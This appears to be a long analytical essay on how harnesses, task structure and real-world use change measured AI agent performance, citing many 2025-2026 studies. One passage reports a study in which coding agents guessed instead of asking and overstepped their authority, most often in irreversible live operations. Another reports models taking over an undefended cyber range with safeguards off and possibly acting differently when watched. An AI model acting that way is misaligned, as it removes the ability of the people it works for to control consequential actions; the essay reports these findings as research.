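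Specialised harnesses are legitimate if users will have them too. A company with thousands of similar tasks can afford to build one. Someone who gives an agent a different job every day will get something closer to the general-purpose result. General-purpose harnesses usually scored lower but were also cheaper, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Agents' results vary between runs, so a difference between two harnesses is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of the same harness differ. Liu and Han measured both differences by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

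No harness was best overall. Each of the three led with two of the seven models, and two tied for the lead with the remaining model. The harnesses also didn't specialise in particular tasks. When only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs, it was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each score 100% on a version of CORE-Bench if someone picked the best harness for each task after seeing the results. Picking this way can raise the score through luck alone, as retries can. A model that succeeds 90% of the time in each of three harnesses, and fails only by chance, will solve 99.9% of tasks in at least one of them, even though nobody could choose the successful harness in advance.

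Liu and Han did find real effects for particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit and OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. These are interactions in the sense of the formula, and a ranking of harnesses based on either model would be wrong for the other.

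Small tests often miss such effects or show effects that aren't real. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. If the results of five tasks change at random in a repeat run, all five will change in the same direction one time in 16. Even the sixfold difference that Gertler and colleagues cited for Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore be due to chance.

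### Similar scores at different prices

A harness can also change how much an agent costs to run. Providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about a word long or shorter, and most harnesses resend the growing history to the model at every step. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was near statistical significance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40.

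That factor is probably too high. Goose, the harness that used the fewest tokens, reportedly used 28,142 per solved task with one of the models. It solved 24 of the 50 tasks and took about 18 turns per attempt, so this comes to about 750 tokens per turn. In Liu and Han's measurements, the standing instructions alone took up 800 tokens in the most minimal harness, and Goose is a much heavier program that loads a list of the project's files at the start. Its counter most likely leaves out some tokens. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the gap.

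Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the provider's list prices, and found smaller but still substantial differences. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest without solving detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was about 8%. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness. A minimal harness isn't always the cheapest, because the model may take more steps in it.

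Harnesses also fail in different ways. In Vats and Golev's runs, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, whereas OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution. With one of the models, their success rates were within two points of each other, but a user has to check OpenHands' work much more carefully. Success rates don't measure this checking, which is a form of human help.

### Whether stronger models need the harness less

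A better model should be able to keep its own notes, recover from its own mistakes and get by with simpler tools. Developers are also training the models themselves to plan, use tools and check their work, as Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Liu and Han tested how one strong model, Claude Opus 5, did with less support. They removed only the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then only the command line, and then tried a version of the program from a year earlier. Each time, the model stayed within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks.

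Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, a study from September, looked for the trend across models. From the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, they took models that had scores both in mini-SWE-agent and in a more elaborate harness. The last column here is an additional calculation from their figures:

| Harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Odds of success multiplied by |
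|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 1.3 |

Odds are a fairer measure of improvement than percentage points, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise. A harness that always doubles the odds of success raises scores from 5% to 9.5%, from 50% to 67%, and from 95% to 97.4%, so the gain in points is largest in the middle. In the table, stronger models gained less even when measured by odds. But the table covers only three models from one developer, and a leaderboard doesn't hold everything else constant.

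Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with ten models, five each from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the advantage of OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest hardly gained at all, scoring 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complicated harness before it can become good enough to do without one.

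On more open-ended tasks, the trend reversed. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write an entire program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode. An elaborate harness may be useful only to a strong model.

The effect of each part of a harness also depends on the model. According to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a planning tool raised the success rates of weaker models but mainly reduced the cost of stronger ones. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using the command line, while models that were good at it did better with the command line alone.

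*LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, also found larger gains for weaker models. In its best harness, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5%, while GPT-5.6-sol went from 60% to 68%. That 8-point gain is an average of large changes in both directions. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6-sol rose from 44% to 100% at spotting the odd one out among memos, but fell from 58% to 42% at a search problem with constraints. In OpenCode, it fell from 44% to 0% at finding pairs of equivalent programs. A strong model can therefore be sensitive to its harness even when its average gain is small.

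*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, from June 2026, found that stronger models don't always depend less on the harness. The researcher, who had predicted that the leading models would depend less on it, tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the easier questions, the smallest Claude model had the widest gap between its best and worst harness, at 23 points. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test, had the widest gap of all, at 28 points.

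The 28-point gap excludes runs hit by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The harness in which Opus did worst also had a web browser, while the other two had a search engine, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organises the work. The researcher had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money, and a harness that makes a model write a plan first probably helps more when the model isn't reasoning on its own. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had a gap of only 6 points on the same questions, so model strength alone doesn't explain the result.

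More recent results show that even a frontier model can perform much better in one reasonable harness than in another. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC Prize's reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize. We can't tell from these two scores whether a weaker model would have gained more or less than 29.7 points from the adapted set-up.

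Whether a harness's influence grows or shrinks with model size can depend on how that influence is measured. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses on very small models using four measures, including the gap between the best and worst harness and the gap to the strongest rival. Some of the measures rise with model size and others fall.

The harness seems to matter less as models master a kind of task, and it can hardly matter on a benchmark where every score is near 100%. It can matter again when models move on to harder tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar process, in which better models take over the harness's simpler jobs and can then use more ambitious harnesses. It adds that some harness will always be necessary when a task is longer than the context window.

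### Harnesses that AI writes

Until recently, people wrote nearly all harnesses, so it was reasonable to treat them as outside help. Now AI systems can write and revise them. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an automatic process examines an agent's failures, proposes changes to the harness, and keeps only those that pass a check for new failures. The model, its tools and its budget stay the same. Success rates rose for all three models tested on all three benchmarks. GLM-5 had the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld.

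Scores also rose on tasks whose failures the process hadn't analysed, so the gains didn't come simply from memorised solutions. But these tasks came from the same benchmarks, and the check for new failures covered them too. The result therefore shows only that a harness can adapt to a particular kind of task.

Some models can't benefit from harness evolution. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports nine attempts to evolve a harness for a planning benchmark. Evolution usually added 0.06 to 0.14 when the model's plans initially scored at least 0.27 out of 1. Three models whose plans initially scored 0.13 to 0.17 gained nothing. One of them delivered plans more often with the new harness, but the plans were still bad. The weakest DeepSeek model that Hu and colleagues tested had the same trouble with OpenCode.

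Whether a self-written harness should count as part of a model's capability depends on the conditions under which the model wrote it. If the model builds its own tools during the test, within the same budget as its competitors and without seeing any grades, the resulting success is the model's own, just as making a jig before cutting twenty identical table legs is part of a joiner's skill.

If the harness evolved over many graded practice runs, the grades are a form of help, and a user with a new kind of task usually has no grader to supply them. If a stronger model wrote the harness, the score reflects the abilities of both models. A harness can also pass from one model to another, so a good score with a ready-made harness doesn't show that the model could have written it. Barbaste and colleagues describe an automatically evolved harness that scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked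 with models from other families.

The total cost also includes writing the harness. If that takes $5,000 of computing and the company then has 10,000 invoices to enter, it adds 50 cents to each invoice. For a job that comes up only once, it adds the whole $5,000, and a person may well be cheaper.

An experimenter could test the ability to build harnesses directly by giving several models a bare harness and an unfamiliar kind of task, and letting each build what it needs within a fixed budget. Running every model in every other model's harness would then show which models build good harnesses and which only work well in them. This would repeat the factorial design with harnesses that the models built themselves.

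Training can hide how much a model depends on its harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Such a model may seem to need little support because people usually test it in the harness it trained with.

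## Experiments that change how structured the task is

An experimenter can also change the task and see which models still perform well. They might remove a crucial detail from the instructions, make the answer harder to check, make the tools start to fail, or add an opponent. Experiments that change only one of these things are rarer than harness comparisons, so some of the evidence comes from comparing tasks that differ in several ways.

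### Three levels of help

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) varied how much of a job the harness does for the model. The agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated data service and submit a clean list. The service sometimes returns an error, sends some records twice, and mixes in rows of totals that don't belong on the list.

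| Level | What the harness does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries after errors, fetches every page, removes duplicates and totals, submits the list | Fills in a few blanks, such as which query to run |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Decides after an error whether to retry or skip |
| L2 | Carries out the model's commands | Everything else, including writing out the clean list |

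The grade, called F1, compares the submitted list with the true one:

F1 = 2 × correct records / (records submitted + records on the true list).

If the true list has 100 records and an agent submits each of them twice, it scores 200 / 300, or about 0.67.

On a task with many duplicates, seven models submitted byte-identical files at L0, and all scored 1.00. At L2, four of them still scored 1.00, but GPT-4o fell to 0.40, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. The benchmark's published leaderboard used L0. On it, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

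The original grader added to the problem because it checked the form of a submission and the agent's own report about it. It gave an invented set of records the same score, 0.987, as the correct set. Replacing only the grader would have changed nothing, since every model submitted the same file at L0, and if only the harness had been replaced, the grader would still have given Llama's wrong records a score of 0.523.

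L2 also showed differences in reliability. Over five tasks with ten runs each, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5 scored zero in its worst run, while Haiku never scored below 0.787. GPT-4o's results on the duplicates task depended on whether it changed a page number that was off by one. In 30 further runs, it succeeded in all 14 where it changed the number and failed in all 16 where it didn't.

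The middle level, L1, was meant to isolate the decision that the errors make difficult, which is whether to skip. But no model chose to skip in any of the 120 runs. All of them recovered about 83% of the records, because a quirk in the simulated service capped the total. More runs wouldn't have helped separate good models from bad ones, since every model made the same choice.

L2 is also flawed, because its scores depend partly on whether a model can copy out a long list. Llama fetched most of the records with help at L1 but submitted an empty list at L2, so its zero partly reflects trouble with copying rather than bad decisions about errors. Zhang and colleagues dropped a sixth task because its 750 rows were more than any model could write in one submission.

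Neither L0 nor L2 gives a model's true score, because the relevant score depends on the harness a company has. A company with the L0 harness might as well buy the cheapest model, since all the models produce the same file, but a company without it needs the L2 ranking. The experiment covers only one kind of work, and nobody knows how often models tie completely in other kinds.

### Vague instructions

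Clear instructions also help agents succeed. *LHAW* (2026) measures this effect by removing information from the instructions for tasks that agents can already do. For most of its tasks, the researchers required each reference model to succeed at least once in three attempts, so that later failures would reflect the missing information rather than the difficulty of the work.

This filter is weaker than it looks, because a model with a 30% chance of success with the full instructions passes it 66% of the time but will still fail 70% of later attempts. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh runs with both the full and the vague instructions. Missing information also doesn't always matter. After trial runs, the researchers classed 35 of their 100 vague versions as benign, presumably because agents could find the missing detail elsewhere or do without it.

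*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests what agents do when they can't tell what the user wants. The researchers gave five combinations of agent and model 69 tasks that involve running software systems, with instructions that may leave the target unclear. They graded whether each agent stayed within its authority, not whether it finished the task. The agents tended to guess rather than ask. They were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage, and they overstepped most often in live operations that are hard to undo.

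Always guessing instead of asking is a bad policy, even for an agent that usually guesses right. If the agent is 90% sure which of two databases to delete, and deleting the wrong one would cost $10,000, guessing has an expected cost of $1,000. Asking might take $5 of an employee's time. If the agent is choosing between two fonts, it should probably just guess. A benchmark that rewards only finished work may hide this difference, especially if nobody is available to answer the agent's questions.

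It also matters who makes the instructions vague. *AM-Bench* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on vague tasks, used GPT-5.6 Sol to help write the tasks, which its researchers then reviewed. Real clients tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, which may be what an outsider can't guess. Deleting a sentence from a complete set of instructions doesn't necessarily leave the same gaps.

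### METR's messiness scores

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's study of *time horizons*, took a broader approach. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. The paper listed 16 signs of *messiness* that METR expected to make real work harder than its test tasks. Examples are a situation that changes while the agent works, a mistake it can't undo, an opponent who exploits errors, and having no ready way to check the answer. Two contractors and a researcher marked which signs each task had, and the number of signs was the task's messiness score.

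The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with the rate predicted from the task's length.

This figure can't reliably correct scores for tasks much messier than those METR tested. For a task with a messiness score of 12, the correction would be about 71 points. The best model, o3, averaged 65% on the largest set of longer tasks, so its corrected score would be below zero. The relationship must stop being linear somewhere beyond the range that METR tested, but we can't tell where from the data.

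Messiness lowered success, but it didn't noticeably slow progress. From January 2023 to May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model exceeded 30% on the messier half, and that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are more like real work. The objection is fair if the question is what an agent could do in 2025, but the similar trends matter more for judging how fast agents were improving. Even the messier half was tidy compared with writing a research paper, so neither argument covers the messiest work.

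Kwa and colleagues also admit that they chose factors that seemed likely to be difficult for the models of the time. This choice builds some of the correlation into the measure and makes the measure less reliable for predicting how later models will perform.

In one of their own experiments, the researchers had an agent find a fact in a folder of research papers. For a messier version, they gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer told the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes on this version instead of 24, but counterintuitively, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%.

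The tidy version's instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out that phrase, it searched more widely. The study included about a hundred runs, and if they were split evenly, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Still, the transcripts explain the gap well, and they show that a detail that helps people can mislead a model.

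### Why simple task properties predict so little

Task length leaves much unexplained about why a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A June 2026 reanalysis of METR's tasks looked for properties other than length that affect how well models do. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent can check its score with little effort, whether it can improve its answer step by step, and whether known methods are enough. The analysis compared these grades with how much better or worse four recent models did than the task's length would predict. The three properties that looked most promising in advance had small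 effects, one of them in the opposite direction from the one expected. Of the other properties, only whether known methods are enough reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on just one of three measures.

This result is weak evidence that structure doesn't matter, because METR's tasks are too similar. They are nearly all technical jobs with clear instructions and automatic grading, so the analysis can't compare them with tasks like persuading a client or choosing a research topic. GPT-5.4 may also have graded the tasks' properties poorly. But the result is a good reason to distrust simple formulas for converting a test score into a score on messier work. The properties may matter mainly in combination, and a yes-or-no grade for each would miss that.

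### Answers that are cheap to check

The contrast is clearer when the tasks differ more. At one extreme, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* requires agents to rewrite whole programs without seeing the original code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, so the original's behaviour determines the answer to every question a client might leave open. Agents can also test their work as they go, although some tests stay hidden until the end.

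Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Since the original code is public, models may have seen it in training. But they also rewrote several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had.

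METR's newest results, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks with very little structure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task takes judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

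The philosophy result is easier to interpret than METR's because it includes a human comparison. METR's staff might reject most test ideas from people too, and accepting none of the AI's ideas is much weaker evidence of poor judgement if they would normally accept one in fifty than if they would accept half. Both results come from recent models, though, so the weakness at judgement has persisted since 2025.

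When work is easy to check, an agent can see what went wrong and try again. Easy checking also helps during training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated where answers are harder to verify.

Comparing finished models on different tasks can't separate the effect of feedback during the task from the effect of practice during training. An experimenter could measure the effect of feedback by hiding the tests from an agent that normally uses them. Measuring the effect of practice would require a kind of task that is easy to check but that developers haven't trained on. If models did badly on it, practice would explain more of their success than feedback does.

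### The case of mathematics

Mathematics has more structure than almost any other subject, and some of AI's most impressive successes have been in it. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). If most of the work followed from one prompt, a harness is unlikely to have contributed much.

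The problems themselves contributed a great deal. An open problem in mathematics is stated exactly and doesn't change while someone works on it, and no client withholds information. A proof is right or wrong, and about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project (2026).

Checking also makes a modest success rate valuable. OpenAI reported results on about 9% of the problems. If a mathematician needed one week per problem to sort good attempts from bad, going through all 4,000 would take 77 years. A computer can do much of this sorting when the model writes its proofs in a checkable form. Mistakes are also found quickly, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

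People had also done important work in advance. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Subhash Khot stated the conjecture in 2002, and other researchers spent years showing why it mattered. Finding a good question is a large part of research, and the model was given this one, much as Dawes's clerk was given the two things to count.

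All this explains why such success came in mathematics before it came in, say, designing useful tests for AI, but the success is still real. Human mathematicians and earlier models had the same precise problem statements and standards of proof and hadn't solved these problems, so the new results must come from a more capable system, including whatever computing power it used.

The work also involved more than searching through known tricks. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

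So the tidiness of mathematics is no reason to discount these results, but it would also be wrong to expect the same results in untidy work. A useful experiment would remove the structure while staying within mathematics. Researchers could give a model a vague idea, such as a pattern in some examples, and have it find the right conjecture before proving it. Mathematicians could then judge, without knowing the author, whether the conjecture was worth proving.

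### A network without defenders

Unlike a mathematical problem, a company under attack tries to stop the attacker. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of two OpenAI models on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, but both models took it over without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

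However, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. This is reasonable in a test of capability, but it means the result doesn't describe what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

The missing defenders could make a large difference. If a break-in takes 40 actions, and defenders have a 1% chance of noticing and stopping each one, the attacker succeeds 67% of the time. If the chance is 5%, the attacker succeeds 13% of the time. A model could have a perfect record on an undefended network in either case. We also can't use the test to estimate how many noticeable actions a model would take on a defended network, because the models had no reason to be discreet and might act differently if someone were watching.

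The lack of any response to the attacks is realistic for some organisations, which have nobody watching their networks at night. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the two models' cyber abilities. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do to a hardened network when no one responds, but it doesn't show how well they would do against an active security team.

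### Learning from the environment

An agent in an unprepared environment may fail at first and then learn how the environment works. *EdgeBench* (2026), a July study by ByteDance's Seed research team, tests this with 134 long tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematics and office work. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, according to the researchers' records, and the agents had at least 12 hours.

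The agents get two kinds of feedback. They can run their own tests as often as they like, and they can submit work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The study's main result is that the average score follows a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here S(t) is the best score reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time to get halfway there, and β determines how steep the rise is. Curves for individual tasks are much more irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, and only the average over many tasks is smooth.

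Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A curve through these three points levels off at about 54 and predicts about 53 after 24 hours, so another twelve hours would add less than two points. The ceiling is only an estimate, but it suggests that extra time soon stops making up for what the agent lacks.

An agent's best score can rise without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances to be lucky. To separate learning from luck, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour runs. It averaged 43.0 in the continuous run, where it kept its files and feedback, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent used what it had found out earlier.

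Most of an agent's attempts may still fail. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but together these helped raise the score from 42.8 to 67.0. The judge graded each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its weakest part was the motion of the two black holes. It then worked on that part for an hour and made its largest gain.

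Newer models learn faster by this measure. On 18 tasks where all models started with similarly low scores, the gain in score over two hours roughly doubled every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. The doubling can't continue for long on the same tasks, because the first attempts scored about 7 and the maximum is 100. A larger gain may partly reflect greater skill at the work itself, since a stronger model can do more with the same feedback.

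These results show that agents can do without some preparation, because they can discover much of what detailed instructions would have contained. But *EdgeBench* replaces that preparation with tasks chosen for their informative feedback and a judge built for each one, which took considerable expert effort. A new employee often has no such judge and has to work out, for example, whether a client's silence means approval or annoyance. Running the same tasks with a judge that answers only once a day, or sometimes gives the wrong score, would show how much of the learning depends on good feedback.

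## Benchmark scores compared with results in real use

A benchmark defines success in advance, but a client, an employer or a patient may want something else. The *field gap* is the difference between a system's benchmark score and its results in real use. Measuring it properly means judging the same work by both standards. Programming offers the closest comparisons, because many benchmark tasks come from real projects whose maintainers are still available to judge the work.

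### Code that passes the tests but wouldn't be accepted

In a study published in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept AI-written patches into their projects, without telling them who had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025.

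The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so even good human work doesn't score 100% by this standard. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of the raw gap reflects how strict or inconsistent reviewers are with everyone.

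Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures involved only code quality. A forecaster who saw only the approval rates would have missed that improvement.

The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI to meet.

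It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Adjusted approval rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points with a standard error of 12.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. In METR's small check of failed patches, this happened on one of 27 tasks. On a benchmark with many such tests, real maintainers could accept more of a model's solutions than the tests pass.

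### Developers who thought they were faster

Most programmers work with an AI system rather than waiting for it to finish a patch alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this way of working, run for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025.

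The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The developers took an estimated 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

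Earlier experiments with set tasks had found that AI sped developers up. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, and AI reduced their time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues also cite a 56% speedup in an experiment where developers wrote a simple web server and could see the tests it had to pass. That task resembles many examples in the models' training data, and developers could do it without knowing the history of a million-line codebase.

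The developers in METR's trial did know that history. They reported that the AI missed important context that no one had written down, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Rejecting that many suggestions can slow work down. Suppose it takes ten minutes to request and check a suggestion, and a good one saves 20 minutes of work. At an acceptance rate of 44%, the average saving is 8.8 minutes, which is less than the ten minutes spent. At 60%, it is 12 minutes, so the developer saves two minutes per suggestion on average.

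The developers' mistaken belief matters because they could choose whether to use AI. If they had always known when it would help, being allowed to use it could not have slowed them down. Some may have accepted a longer task because AI made it easier. But they also misjudged the time afterwards, so people's reports of how much AI helps them are poor evidence of whether it does better or worse in real use than on benchmarks.

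The trial was small, and it tested AI on projects where the human developers were unusually strong. A newcomer to the same project might have gained from AI, because the newcomer would also have lacked the context that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. They also found early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of such tasks right but left out documentation and tests.

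### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a new trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026, based on more than 800 tasks:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
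| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures suggest that AI had become more useful, but METR considers them unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

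Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Eighty take two hours with or without AI, while the other 20 take ten hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would reduce the total from 360 hours to 200, or by 44%. If the developer keeps those 20 tasks out of the trial, it will show no effect.

The missing tasks bias the result only if AI really would have helped more with them. Developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. But developers who overestimate AI's help on every task may still be able to tell where it helps most. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. I see no better reading of the evidence, but how much larger is unknown.

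Other problems have the same effect or make the times hard to interpret. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

METR repeated its study, although The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* reported that it had been unable to. AI's popularity made the new results hard to trust, and the same could happen in any trial that requires people to give up a tool they like. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing convenient ones, but would also bring back some of the artificiality that the first trial was designed to avoid.

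### Freelance projects

In October 2025, two benchmarks of professional work produced very different results for the same generation of models. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of experienced professionals. The best models came close to the experts in the quality of their work. But in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to the standard of the professional who had originally done them.

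The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. An AI agent gets the client's written brief and files and might have to produce an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a computer game. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average cost was $633.

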